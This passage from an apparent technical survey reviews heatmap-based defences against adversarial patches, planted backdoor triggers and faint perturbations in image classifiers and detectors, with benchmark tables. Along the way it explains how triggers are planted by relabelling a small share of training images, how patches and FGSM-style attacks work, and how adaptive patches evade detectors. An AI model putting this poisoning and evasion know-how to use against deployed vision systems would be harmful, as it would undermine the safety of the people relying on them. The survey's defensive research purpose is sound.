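where $\beta$ is the threshold and $B_\beta$ is the resulting grid of hot cells. *M* is a CAM-style sum in which every map has a weight of 1. It involves no target class and no gradient, so it shows where the early layer responded strongly, whether or not that response affected the prediction. A dog's collar could be hot in *M* without contributing to any class score.

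The curves help because a patch tends to produce very high activations in a small area. The thresholds are fractions of the maximum, so a higher maximum pushes ordinary cells below even the low thresholds. Activations in a clean image are more uniform. A clean row such as 6, 7, 5, 8, 6, 7, 5 has all seven cells above 60% of its maximum, while image A has two and image B has four. A second patch adds hot cells, but the curve still drops early. Byrd Victorica and colleagues found the same general pattern on all four of their datasets, with one patch or several.

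The network in step 6 learns from clean photographs and copies of them with one patch each. For one dataset, just 123 photographs and their patched copies were enough.

SpaNN detects patches but does not localise them. It finds clusters as an intermediate step, but outputs a single score for the whole image.

### Detection with one, two and four patches

Byrd Victorica and colleagues used SpaNN to protect two models, YOLOv2 and ResNet-50. YOLOv2 is an object detector, which draws labelled boxes around the things it finds. They tested it on photographs of people (INRIA Person) and everyday objects (Pascal VOC), using patches that stop it from detecting an object. A single patch covered 20% of the object's box, and each patch in a pair covered 10%. They tested ResNet-50 on ImageNet and CIFAR-10 with patches optimised separately for each photograph, which SentiNet's pasting test can miss.

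The SpaNN paper compares SpaNN with Themis and three other defences: Jedi, NAPGuard and ObjectSeeker. Jedi masks areas where pixel values are unusually varied. NAPGuard is an object detector trained to find patches. ObjectSeeker, which works only for object detection, hides one part of the image at a time and compares the outputs. Half of the images in each test were clean, so guessing would score 50%.

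| Dataset and number of patches | SpaNN | Themis | Jedi | NAPGuard | ObjectSeeker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INRIA, one | 90.2% | 87.9% | 68.9% | 65.9% | 67.4% |
| INRIA, two | 95.1% | 92.6% | 62.3% | 70.5% | 59.8% |
| Pascal VOC, one | 86.1% | 80.5% | 65.2% | 56.7% | 57.6% |
| Pascal VOC, two | 91.2% | 83.5% | 62.3% | 65.1% | 53.3% |
| ImageNet, one | 96.7% | 97.7% | 89.1% | 69.8% | – |
| ImageNet, two | 96.6% | 63.9% | 83.0% | 75.8% | – |
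| ImageNet, four | 97.3% | 57.8% | 80.0% | 88.7% | – |

The table counts only patches that fooled the model. On ImageNet, SpaNN's accuracy hardly changed with the number of patches, and on the other two datasets it rose with a second patch. On CIFAR-10 it was about 99% or higher throughout. Themis did slightly better than SpaNN on ImageNet with a single patch.

SpaNN has a larger advantage on patches that fail to fool the model. With one such patch on ImageNet, it was right 96.4% of the time, compared with 59.2% for Themis and 49.8% for Jedi. Those two raise an alarm only if covering a region changes the output, and covering a failed patch usually doesn't change it. SpaNN can therefore warn of an attack before it succeeds, but its alarm doesn't show whether the patch affected the prediction.

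The INRIA figures are the least certain. The patch fooled YOLOv2 on only 66 of the 288 test photographs, so the 90.2% comes from 132 images, and the true accuracy could plausibly be from 84% to 94%. SpaNN is also less accurate on unfamiliar patches. Its network learned from a different patch, and its accuracy on new photographs with that patch was 97.6% for INRIA and 95.7% for Pascal VOC.

An accuracy of 96.7% on a balanced test means the miss rate and the false-alarm rate average 3.3%. If the two rates were equal and 1 image in 1,000 carried a patch, only about 3% of SpaNN's alarms would be correct, little better than SentiNet's 2% under the same assumption.

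### Speed, retraining and adaptive attackers

SpaNN needs only one run of the protected model, while SentiNet needs hundreds. Clustering takes up the rest of the time, so the running time grows roughly in proportion to the number of thresholds. It doesn't grow with the number of patches, and clean images take slightly longer than patched ones. SpaNN's accuracy on single patches in ImageNet photographs was 93.4% with four thresholds, 95.8% with ten, 96.6% with 20 and 96.9% with 50. Byrd Victorica and colleagues consider ten a good compromise. With ten thresholds, SpaNN is nearly as fast as Themis and NAPGuard.

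The SpaNN paper names retraining as the method's main limitation. The curves for clean images differ between models and datasets, so each new setting needs its own detector and, usually, examples of attacks. A version trained only on clean photographs, with random numbers in place of attacks, had an accuracy on single patches of 93.8% on ImageNet, but only 71.7% on Pascal VOC with the patch that makes objects vanish.

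Byrd Victorica and colleagues also tested single patches designed to evade SpaNN on INRIA. These patches lowered SpaNN's detection rate, but their ability to hide people fell even faster. The researchers did not try adaptive attacks that used several patches or targeted the classifier.

### From detecting patches to removing them

In *Saliuitl* (2025), Byrd Victorica, Dán and Sandberg added a second stage that finds and removes the patches. After an alarm, Saliuitl goes through the thresholds again, from the highest down. At each one, it fills in the clustered areas by blending in their surroundings, then reruns the model. With a classifier, it stops as soon as the predicted class changes. It always stops before covering half of the image.

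On ImageNet, this restored the correct class for 88.7% of the photographs in which one patch had fooled the classifier, 85.4% with two patches and 84.4% with four. It lost fewer than 1% of the predictions on clean images. As with Februus, these results suggest that the filled areas usually covered enough of the patches to stop them working. The recovery rate was lower for triangular patches, at 50.7%, possibly because convolutional filters are square.

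Object detection was harder too. Saliuitl undid 59.1% of the successful one-patch attacks on INRIA and 38.7% of the two-patch attacks, although SpaNN detected attacks with over 90% accuracy in both cases. The curves can show that an image contains patches even when the clusters don't cover them well enough to undo the attack.

### Comparing two frames of a driving video

A patch that makes objects vanish works by lowering class scores, so an ordinary heatmap may not highlight it. If a detector no longer reports a car, there is also no prediction to explain. In *A Real-Time Defense Against Object Vanishing Adversarial Patch Attacks for Object Detection*, Mu (2024) avoids this problem by explaining the difference between the outputs for two video frames.

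Mu's defence, ADAV, is meant for self-driving cars. A car that was on the road half a second ago should usually still be there, in nearly the same place. ADAV compares the detector's output for the current frame, $f(x_t)$, with the stored output $r$ from half a second earlier:

$$D = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big(f_i(x_t) - r_i\big)^2, \qquad \text{heatmap} = \frac{\partial D}{\partial x_t}$$

where *n* is the number of values in the output. A patch that hides several cars makes *D* large, and the gradient shows which pixels drive it up. Squaring removes the sign, so it doesn't matter that the patch lowers scores, and nobody has to choose a target class. In Mu's data, *D* averaged 25.5 for two clean frames and 46.9 when the second frame contained a patch.

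ADAV computes the heatmap only when *D* exceeds a threshold. It then adds up the heat in squares of 20 by 20 pixels, masks the squares whose totals exceed a threshold adapted to that frame, and runs the detector again. Many small squares together can cover an irregular patch.

Mu tested ADAV with YOLOv5s, a fast object detector, on 100 dashboard videos and 100 copies with a moving patch added digitally. ADAV flagged 95% of the frames in which the patch was larger than 80% of its design size, but only 52% of those in which it was smaller. For the larger patches, 83% of the flagged frames had been altered and 88% of all decisions were correct. These figures imply that ADAV also flagged nearly a fifth of clean frames.

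False alarms do little damage, because the second stage often finds nothing unusual to mask. On clean video, ADAV lowered the detector's mean average precision only from 0.46 to 0.44. This score runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well the detector's boxes match the real objects. On attacked video, ADAV raised it from 0.22 to 0.36, recovering a little over half of the loss caused by the patch.

YOLOv5s processed 63 frames a second without a defence. With ADAV, it processed 56 on clean video but only 20 on attacked video. The cameras recorded 30 frames a second, so ADAV would fall behind during a continuous attack.

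Two parts of the design are open to doubt. Mu computes the gradient with Guided Backpropagation, which fails the randomisation test, so some of the heat may reflect the patch's sharp edges. ADAV also stores the output of every frame it doesn't flag and treats it as clean. It misses about half of the affected frames when a patch on a road sign is far away and looks small. The patch's effect could therefore enter the reference output before the car gets close, and later frames would differ less from the reference.

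### Patch detectors in 2026

Newer defences reportedly outperform several older ones, but the published comparisons don't show whether any of them beats SpaNN. Some of the newer defences still use heatmaps, and their heatmaps measure different things.

Wang, Ni and colleagues presented APEX in *Adversarial Patch EXterminator* in 2026. It computes two heatmaps from the image itself, one marking areas whose pixels have little statistical connection with their neighbours and the other marking abrupt edges. APEX combines them and uses a segmentation model to turn the highlighted areas into precise masks. It uses the protected model only to propose areas to search. On a well-known patch that hides people, APEX found 82.4% of the patches with an intersection over union above 0.5, compared with 68.9% for PAD, an earlier defence that also builds heatmaps from the image. Wang, Ni and colleagues did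 not compare APEX with SpaNN. APEX takes 7 to 9 seconds per image on one graphics card, which is too slow for most live video.

A heatmap of this kind shows what looks out of place, whether or not it affected a prediction. When the researchers added patches to abstract paintings, APEX's false-positive rate was 27.5%, partly because the brushwork resembled the texture of a patch. Adaptive attacks reduced APEX's protection only slightly.

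Other defences do not use heatmaps. *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) feeds the features of a vision transformer to a simple classifier. In the researchers' tests, it beat most versions of a 2023 detector, but they did not compare it with SpaNN. *DisPatch* (2025) regenerates the whole image with a diffusion model (an image generator that works by removing noise), then replaces the adversarial regions with their regenerated versions. In *False Positives Matter*, Jing, Wang and colleagues (2026) blame false alarms on detectors' lack of semantic understanding. Their method uses reasoning about what the image contains, and they report that it doubles localisation accuracy.

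Model-based heatmaps are now also used to protect robots. *RECLAIM* (2026) uses the attention of the model that controls the robot to choose which part of the camera image to repair. Under one patch attack, it raised the robot's success rate from 0% to 52.9%, about 12 percentage points more than a faster version of PAD did. Its masks also fitted the patches better, with an intersection over union of 50.8% against 37.7%. RECLAIM beat APEX by 28 points on one set of tasks and 12 on another. In this setting at least, the model's attention was more useful than image statistics alone. Another defence, *Detect and Suppress* (2026), reads the robot model's internal features and intervenes only when it detects a patch; intervening all the time reduced the robot's success rate to zero.

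Results on standard photographs may not carry over to other settings. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) tested PAD and NAPGuard on high-resolution driving images. PAD often missed the patch and sometimes masked buildings behind pedestrians, while NAPGuard's average precision was half its score on INRIA. *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (2026) notes that researchers had evaluated earlier physical defences only on patches, and not on clothing printed all over with an adversarial texture.

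A patch can also be confined to a small area without drawing the model's attention. With the nearly invisible patches in *IAP* (2025), the region of highest attention did not overlap the patch in about 70% of cases.

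## Planted triggers as a test of heatmap methods

Planting a backdoor in a network is another way to test heatmaps on images where the right answer is largely known. Suppose a researcher trains a network to label any image containing a yellow square as "tench", a kind of fish. The network labels a photograph of a harvester correctly, but the label changes to "tench" when the researcher adds the square. The square caused the change, and the researcher knows which pixels it occupies, so a good heatmap for "tench" should highlight them.

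Lin, Lee and Celik (2020) show a heatmap failing on this example in *What Do You See?*. The heatmap highlighted the harvester in the original photograph, but with the square in the bottom-right corner, it highlighted some hay rather than the square.

Researchers add the trigger to a small share of the training images, change their labels to the target class and train the network. They then check that the network still classifies clean images well and that it usually assigns images with the trigger to the target class. Guo and colleagues leave images of the target class out of the second check, since the network should assign them to that class anyway. Finally, the researchers draw heatmaps for new images with the trigger and compare the heatmaps with the trigger's known position.

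The trigger's position is an imperfect ground truth for judging heatmaps. A network may need only one corner of the square, and a faithful heatmap would then highlight only that corner. Backdoors are also unusually strong associations, so a method that finds them could still miss subtler causes.

### Triggers with and without a location

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted 12 triggers of three kinds in a ResNet-50.

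| Kind | Triggers | Change to the training data | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | smiley, clownfish, green star, strawberry | a 64-by-64-pixel picture at a random position, and a new label | 92–98% |
| Style | jaguar, elephant skin, jellybeans, wood grain | a new texture for the whole image, and a new label | 82–100% |
| Natural object | fork, apple, sandwich, donut | only a new label for photographs that already contain the object | 31–43% |

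The researchers changed about one training image in 3,000 to plant the patch and style triggers, and one in 1,500 to plant each object trigger. The network's accuracy on clean images fell by 2.9 percentage points.

Half of the patches and styles work only on images of one class. For example, the green star makes the network classify a wallet as an orangutan, but doesn't do this to other objects. The wallet is therefore part of the cause, so a faithful heatmap for "orangutan" could highlight both the wallet and the star.

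A style trigger alters the whole image, so there is no specific region for a heatmap to find. Style transfer redraws an image in the texture of another while keeping its layout. If the texture comes from a picture of jellybeans, a piggy bank stays in place, but it and its background both take on the look of jellybeans. Every heatmap therefore has 100% of its heat inside the altered region, and a uniform heatmap gets a perfect intersection over union.

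A natural object used as a trigger does have a location in the image, but nobody has altered the photograph. If the network classifies a picture with a fork in it as "cicada", the heatmap may correctly highlight the fork, but the tampering was in the training labels.

### An edge detector as the baseline

Casper and colleagues used only the patch triggers to test heatmaps. They applied 16 methods to 100 images on a ResNet-50 and a VGG-19 with the same backdoors. They scored each heatmap by its pixel-by-pixel correlation with a mask that was 1 on the patch and 0 elsewhere. For comparison, they scored an edge detector, which doesn't use the network.

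Only occlusion consistently beat the edge detector. Five other methods did slightly better than the edge detector on average, including plain gradients and LIME, which covers many combinations of regions and fits a simple linear model to the resulting scores. Guided Grad-CAM, the only CAM method tested, did not beat the edge detector on average. Casper and colleagues had blurred the borders of the patches to stop the network from learning sharp edges, which also made the patches harder for the edge detector to find.

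However, correlation measures how closely a heatmap matches the whole patch, which is harder than showing where it is. In a 224-pixel image, a heatmap that highlights only a 32-by-32-pixel square inside the patch scores just 0.48, and one that highlights a 128-by-128-pixel square around the patch scores 0.43. An investigator could find the patch with either heatmap.

Casper and colleagues warn that occlusion has trouble with very small features, very large ones and sets of features that work together. Their result is also weak evidence about ordinary Grad-CAM or Score-CAM, because Guided Grad-CAM includes Guided Backpropagation, which fails the randomisation test.

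All these methods need an image that already contains the trigger. Casper and colleagues tested nine tools that need only the model and construct pictures of what might set off a backdoor. For each tool, 100 people tried to pick the true trigger from eight options. No single tool led to a correct choice more than half the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing.

### How much of the trigger a heatmap covers

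Lin and colleagues measured coverage more directly, using 36 backdoored networks built from VGG16, ResNet-50 and AlexNet. Half of the networks had a single trigger, a grey square 20, 40 or 60 pixels wide, placed either in the bottom-right corner or at a random position. The others had eight triggers each, which differed in colour, shape or texture, and each trigger made the network predict a different class.

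For each of 100 test images, they drew the smallest box around the edges in the heatmap and calculated its intersection over union with the trigger. They also replaced everything in the box with the original pixels and checked whether the network returned to the correct class. This test shows whether the box covered enough of the trigger to disable it. The table gives averages of their results for the 18 networks with a single trigger.

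| Method | Intersection over union | Images restored to the correct class |
|---|---|---|
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.51 | 74% |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.49 | 73% |
| Plain gradients | 0.46 | 74% |
| LIME | 0.43 | 82% |
| Feature ablation | 0.40 | 71% |
| Occlusion | 0.37 | 58% |
| Grad-CAM | 0.31 | 60% |

Like occlusion, feature ablation changes one group of pixels at a time and records the effect on the score, but it divides the image into fixed groups instead of sliding a window.

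Grad-CAM's average combines very different results for the three networks. The method restored 88% of the images on ResNet-50, 52% on AlexNet and under 40% on VGG16. Lin and colleagues found that its box usually covered the whole trigger on ResNet-50, but only a small area inside it on the other two. This may be partly because only ResNet-50 ends in CAM's pooling layer, although the networks differ in many other ways.

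A heatmap method can remove the trigger completely even when its overlap score is low. For the smallest trigger in the corner, Grad-CAM on ResNet-50 had an overlap of only 0.16 but restored every image, because its box was much larger than the trigger.

In one AlexNet example, the box matched a small trigger almost perfectly, but the few pixels left over still caused the wrong prediction. On VGG16, plain gradients highlighted only the edges of large triggers, and the remaining interior often still caused wrong predictions. A defender who removes only the brightest area may therefore leave a working trigger behind. Lin and colleagues could also replace the removed pixels from the original photograph, whereas a real defender has to guess what was under the trigger.

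The trigger's position affects the ranking. Occlusion moves its window in fixed steps, which may not line up with the trigger. Its average overlap was 0.46 for triggers in the corner and 0.29 for those at random positions, so a benchmark with all its triggers in one corner would overstate its performance.

On the networks with eight triggers, LIME restored 97% of the images on average and Grad-CAM restored 68%. The rates for randomly placed shapes on VGG16 are less reliable. They are all multiples of 25%, which suggests that they were calculated from very few images.

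LIME succeeded, but it is slow because it has to run the network on many altered copies of the image. Occlusion and feature ablation do the same, and feature ablation took more than 75 seconds per heatmap on VGG16. The gradient methods and Grad-CAM were much faster. Score-CAM would belong to the slower group.

In *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) object that Lin and colleagues didn't guarantee that the trigger alone caused the change in prediction. They also consider overlap ratios too insensitive. Their benchmark, BackX, mainly uses a half-transparent watermark as the trigger. It replaces a growing share of the heatmap's hottest pixels with those from the image before the trigger was added, and records how often the attack still works. It also measures the share of the trigger's pixels that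 the heatmap highlights.

On backdoored ResNet-18 networks, methods that score individual pixels generally did better than Grad-CAM and FullGrad, which both enlarge a coarse map. Guided Grad-CAM improved on Grad-CAM on all three datasets, which fits Lin and colleagues' results. Making the watermark more visible did not make it easier to locate. Yang and colleagues suggest that a clear trigger is easy enough to learn without finely tuning the network's weights to it.

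Lin and colleagues, Casper and colleagues, and Yang and colleagues did not test Score-CAM. It has the same resolution as Grad-CAM, so it would probably outline small triggers just as roughly. It is not known whether its weights would pick out the right activation maps more often than Grad-CAM's.

### What people notice

A person usually has to interpret the heatmap, and may overlook a trigger even if the heatmap highlights it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied this problem with models that had learned an irrelevant signal. The signal was a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They added the tag to the hand X-rays of all the children in one age group, and the network learned to assign any X-ray with the tag to that group. This works much like a backdoor, although such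 tags can also get into training data by accident.

The researchers first compared heatmaps by computer, using four gradient-based methods and no CAM method. For dog photographs with a tag, they measured the similarity between each heatmap and a picture marking only the tag. With networks that relied on the tag, the similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.88 depending on the method. With networks that hardly responded to the tag, it was still between 0.73 and 0.81. Some of this similarity may come from dark areas that the two pictures share, but a tag that appeared bright in the heatmap was clearly weak evidence that the network had used it. For the blurred background, the similarity was at most 0.35 even when the network relied on the blur.

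They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, to assess a dog-breed classifier. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend the classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers warned one group, but not the other, that the classifier might rely on irrelevant signals. The table shows the median ratings for classifiers that did rely on such a signal, so lower is better.

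| What participants saw | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 3 | 3 |
| The most influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores (TCAV) | 3 | 2 |

SmoothGrad averages the gradients for many noisy copies of an image. Its heatmaps raised some doubt, lowering the median rating by a point, but participants still didn't reject the classifier. They rejected it only when they had both a warning and concept scores, which measure how strongly a class depends on a concept the user names in advance, such as stripes.

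Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues conclude that explanations can confirm a suspicion about a visible signal but are unreliable for discovering an unknown one. Someone who suspects the hospital tag can choose an X-ray with a tag, draw the heatmap for the age group linked to it and check whether the tag is bright. Without that suspicion, they have no reason to choose that X-ray or age group. Heatmaps for X-rays without the tag gave no conclusive sign that anything was wrong. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), however, argues that some explanation methods may be effective even when the signal is unknown.

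Examining a suspicious image is easier in one respect than judging a whole model. If the image contains a trigger that worked, the investigator already has the right image and can start with the predicted class. But they still don't know what the trigger looks like. If the heatmap highlights a flag badge, they could easily mistake the badge for a harmless detail of someone's shirt.

Two recent studies examined how people spot altered images, but neither gave them heatmaps. In *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026), 153 people judged, without a time limit, whether images were real or edited by AI. They were right about 71.6% of the real images, but only 63.8% and 56.2% of two kinds of edited image, which leaves plenty of room for a tool to help. *Attention Capture Is Not Detection* (2026) tracked the gaze of 59 people doing a similar task and distinguished between looking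 at an edit and recognising it as one. A heatmap could direct someone's gaze to the right place, but they would still have to recognise the edit.

The most encouraging figures come from a factory inspection study cited in *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), in which heatmaps raised the share of defects that inspectors found from 82.0% to 93.0%. Their balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on defective and sound products, rose from 88.6% to 96.3%, and they worked just as fast. But inspectors know what kinds of defect to expect, so their task is closer to confirming a suspicion than to discovering an unknown trigger.

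### Using the heatmap to narrow the search

A defence can use a heatmap without relying on it for the trigger's exact outline. Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Evolutionary Trigger Detection and Lightweight Model Repair Based Backdoor Defense*, use Grad-CAM only to choose an area, then search for the trigger by trial and error. For each suspect image, their method, CETF, works as follows:

1. Draw a Grad-CAM heatmap, keep the area above 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1, and put an enlarged rectangle around it.
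2. Start with 40 random rectangles as candidate triggers, searching mainly within this area.
3. Score each candidate by covering it in the suspect image and by pasting it onto ten clean images.
4. Make a new version of each candidate by shifting its position and size by 0.3 times the difference between two other candidates. Mix the new values with the old ones, and keep the new version if it scores higher.
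5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for up to 100 rounds, stopping early if the best score no longer improves.
6. Paste the best candidate onto a set of clean images. If more than half of them change to the suspect image's class, treat the candidate as a trigger.

If the best score is below zero, CETF skips the last step and passes the image as clean. The score of a candidate *u* is

$$\text{score}(u) = 1000\, c(u) + 1000\, p(u) - \frac{s(u)^2}{S}$$

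where *c* is 1 if covering the candidate changes the prediction and 0 otherwise, *p* is the share of the ten clean images that change to the suspect image's class, *s* is the candidate's area in pixels, and *S* is the area of the whole image. The next table applies the formula to a 224-pixel image with invented results.

| Candidate | Does covering it change the prediction? | Clean images that change | Area penalty | Score |
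|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger, 40 by 40 | yes | 10 of 10 | 51 | 1,949 |
| Trigger and surroundings, 80 by 80 | yes | 10 of 10 | 816 | 1,184 |
| Dog's head, 80 by 80 | yes | 0 of 10 | 816 | 184 |
| Whole dog, 150 by 150 | yes | 8 of 10 | 10,089 | −8,289 |

The penalty makes the search shrink the rectangle until it fits the trigger closely. It also excludes large objects that change predictions just by covering the picture. SentiNet handles these objects by pasting noise of the same shape. The dog's head has a positive score, but it fails the final pasting test.

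At this image size, no candidate covering more than about 20% of the image can score above zero. The toaster patch in SentiNet's tests covered about a quarter of each image, so CETF could detect the patch only by finding a smaller piece of it that still worked.

Zhou, Ye and colleagues compared CETF with Februus, which removes and repaints the area that Grad-CAM highlights. They used one network for road signs and two for faces.

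| Network | Attack success with Februus | Attack success with CETF | Clean accuracy without a defence | Clean accuracy with Februus | Clean accuracy with CETF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, road signs | 0.49% | 0% | 99.97% | 77.02% | 99.97% |
| VGG16, faces | 92.83% | 0% | 95.52% | 89.59% | 94.77% |
| MobileNet, faces | 3.48% | 0.72% | 93.30% | 75.56% | 93.10% |

Without a defence, the attacks succeeded at least 99% of the time. Februus failed on VGG16 because the trigger was fairly large and Grad-CAM highlighted only part of it, so the rest could still set off the attack. Lin and colleagues had seen the same fault in Grad-CAM on VGG16.

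The comparison probably makes Februus look worse than it is. In its developers' tests on German road signs, it reduced accuracy by less than 2 percentage points, compared with 23 here. The developers had adjusted the size of the removed region to each task, and different settings may explain much of the gap.

CETF also works when an image contains several triggers. With two or three triggers on a face, the attack never succeeded against CETF, but it succeeded 28.5% and 50.9% of the time, respectively, against Februus. Pasting a single trigger onto clean images is enough to reveal it, even if covering it in the original image changes nothing.

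Once CETF has isolated the trigger, the defender can also repair the network. Zhou, Ye and colleagues pasted the extracted triggers onto two clean images per class, kept the correct labels and trained the networks a little further. This reduced the attack's success to zero on all three networks without lowering their accuracy.

Over 100 rounds, the search takes about 44,000 model runs, because it scores 40 candidates per round and each score takes 11 runs. SentiNet's pasting test takes about 600. In one example, the search finished after 11 rounds, or nearly 5,000 runs.

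The heatmap saves some of this time by giving the search a smaller area to start from. Zhou, Ye and colleagues say that CETF could work without Grad-CAM, but they didn't test it that way, so how much time the heatmap saves is unknown. A rough heatmap is good enough, as long as the highlighted area includes the trigger. If an attacker has kept the heatmap from highlighting the trigger, the search will concentrate on the wrong area, and the defender would do better to search the whole image.

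## Faint perturbations spread over the whole image

SentiNet and CETF can't test a faint perturbation, because it leaves no separate region to cut out. The attacker may have changed every pixel, so a hot region in the heatmap shows where the perturbation affected the model, not where the attacker altered the image.

The simplest attack of this kind is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It moves every colour value up or down by the same small amount ε, in whichever direction makes the model's answer worse:

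$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x, y)\big)$$

Here *J* measures the model's error in predicting the correct class *y*. A 224-pixel colour image contains 150,528 values. Suppose moving any one of them across its full range would change a class score by 0.001. Moving all of them by 8/255 of the range in the harmful direction changes the score by 150,528 × 0.001 × 8/255, or about 4.7. If the directions are random, most of the changes cancel out, and the typical total is about 0.012. The two altered images look the same to a person, but the model misclassifies only the first.

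Other attacks refine this idea. BIM, also called iterative FGSM, takes many small steps, and PGD does the same from a random starting point. DeepFool and the C&W attack look for the smallest change that fools the model. Attackers also use such perturbations against vision-language models.

### Raising one class and lowering another

To change a prediction, a perturbation can raise the score of the wrong class, lower the score of the right one, or do both. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarial Examples by Activation Promotion and Suppression*, worked out which of these happens in each part of an image. They divided attacked ImageNet photographs into squares of 13 by 13 pixels, removed the perturbation from one square at a time and ran the network again. For square *i* they calculated

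$$d_{0,i} = Z_{0}(x' - \delta_i) - Z_{0}(x'), \qquad d_{t,i} = Z_{t}(x') - Z_{t}(x' - \delta_i), \qquad r_i = \log_2 \frac{d_{t,i}}{d_{0,i}}$$

where $\delta_i$ is the perturbation in that square, $Z_0$ is the score of the correct class and $Z_t$ is the score of the class the attacker wants. They replaced negative differences with a small positive number so that the logarithm exists.

If removing the perturbation from a square raises the "dog" score by 0.8 and lowers the "toaster" score by 0.2, then *r* is log₂(0.25), or −2. Xu, Liu and colleagues call squares below −1 suppression-dominated, because the perturbation there works mainly by lowering the "dog" score. Squares above +1 are promotion-dominated, and in squares between −1 and +1 the perturbation has both effects. In one of their examples, the perturbation makes the network classify a Japanese spaniel as a "bullfrog". The suppressing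 squares are on the dog's face, and the promoting squares are in the area that the network identifies as a bullfrog's face.

These roles match the heatmaps of the two classes. For an image of a badger that the network misread as a "computer", Xu, Liu and colleagues drew CAM heatmaps for both classes before and after the attack, all four on a common scale. The attack weakened the hot region for "badger" and strengthened the one for "computer". A library that rescales each heatmap separately would have hidden much of this change.

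Changing a single pixel can both lower the correct class's score and raise the wrong class's score if the pixel lies where the two classes' heatmaps overlap. Without an overlap, the attacker has to change pixels in both regions. When Xu, Liu and colleagues restricted an attack to the region that was hot for the correct class, the largest change rose from 0.25 to 1.2 in the example they show, because the attack could no longer use the region that promotes the wrong class.

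A defender normally draws the heatmap for the predicted class, so they see where the attack promoted the wrong class but miss where it suppressed the correct one. To see the suppression, they would have to know the correct class, and even then a suppressed region looks as cold as one that never mattered. *DiffGradCAM* (2025) points out that the predicted class's heatmap can also miss promotion if the wrong class's score rises without changing the prediction.

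To measure how well a heatmap predicts the position of a perturbation, Xu, Liu and colleagues took the hottest 30% of the heatmap and calculated

$$\text{IS} = \frac{\lVert B \circ \delta \rVert_2}{\lVert \delta \rVert_2}$$

where *B* is 1 in that region and 0 elsewhere. If an attack changes every pixel by the same amount, this score is √0.3, or about 0.55, whatever the heatmap looks like. Of the four attacks they tested, iterative FGSM, which changes every pixel, had the lowest scores. The highest scores went to an attack that gathers its changes into small groups of pixels. A heatmap can therefore help to locate a perturbation, but only if the attacker chose to concentrate it.

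### Heatmaps before and after an attack

In *Generalizing Adversarial Explanations with Grad-CAM*, Chakraborty, Trehan and colleagues (2022) measured how much adversarial attacks change Grad-CAM heatmaps. They trained five networks to recognise 50 people, then used FGSM on one network, ResNet50, to make the perturbations they applied to the test images for all five. They compared each photograph's heatmaps before and after the attack using a dissimilarity score of (1 − SSIM)/2, where 0 means identical heatmaps and 0.25 means a structural similarity (SSIM) of 0.5.

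| Network | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, ε = 0.01 | Accuracy, ε = 0.10 | Heatmap dissimilarity, ε = 0.01 | Heatmap dissimilarity, ε = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 91.9% | 91.6% | 89.9% | 0.099 | 0.127 |
| ResNet50 | 90.5% | 91.9% | 70.6% | 0.128 | 0.292 |
| ResNet101 | 90.9% | 92.2% | 61.8% | 0.085 | 0.262 |
| Inception v3 | 88.5% | 88.5% | 25.3% | 0.161 | 0.296 |
| Xception | 92.6% | 92.6% | 56.4% | 0.162 | 0.280 |

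The heatmaps changed on every network, generally more as the attack got stronger. Chakraborty and colleagues could not predict how they would change. Sometimes the background was highlighted, and sometimes the highlighted region grew or shrank.

The weakest attack hardly affected accuracy, yet it produced between a third and four fifths of the heatmap shift that the strongest attack caused. A defender therefore cannot take a shifted heatmap as a sign that the model has been fooled. Chakraborty and colleagues did not test random noise of the same strength, so part of the shift may be Grad-CAM's response to any small disturbance. They regard VGG16 as the most stable of the five networks, but the perturbation was made for ResNet50 and may have worked poorly against VGG16.

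An attack can also succeed without changing the heatmap much. *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-hoc OOD Detectors* (Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) compares Grad-CAM heatmaps for clean and attacked images on CIFAR and ImageNet networks. DeepFool changed the prediction every time, but it left the heatmap almost unchanged in many images.

Both studies need the clean original of each image, which a defender does not have. A defender who did have it could subtract it from the perturbed image and see the perturbation directly, without a heatmap. A practical detector needs another comparison, and researchers have tried adding noise to the image, generating a heatmap for a second class, and subtracting one kind of heatmap from another.

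### Adding noise to a suspect image

Bhusal, Clifford and colleagues (2024), in *PASA*, compare an image with a noisy copy of itself. They add random noise *η*, run the model again and measure two changes:

$$\delta_1 = \lVert Z(x+\eta) - Z(x) \rVert_1, \qquad \delta_2 = \lVert \mathrm{IG}(x+\eta) - \mathrm{IG}(x) \rVert_1$$

*Z* is the list of class scores and IG is a heatmap from Integrated Gradients, a method outside the CAM family that scores individual pixels. It starts from a baseline image *u*, moves in a straight line to the actual image and averages the gradient on the way:

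$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - u_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(u + \alpha (x-u)\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

This largely avoids saturation. In the earlier example of a score that rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat, the gradient at *a* = 2 is zero. But over the path from 0 to 2, the gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so its average is 0.5 and the feature gets 2 × 0.5 = 1, the full score.

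PASA learns the normal range of both changes from 5,000 clean images and flags an image that falls outside it. The paper is inconsistent about whether one or both changes must be abnormal. The noise is much stronger than the attack. For ImageNet, the noise has a standard deviation of 35% of the image's range, or about 89 on a scale from 0 to 255, while a typical perturbation changes no value by more than 8.

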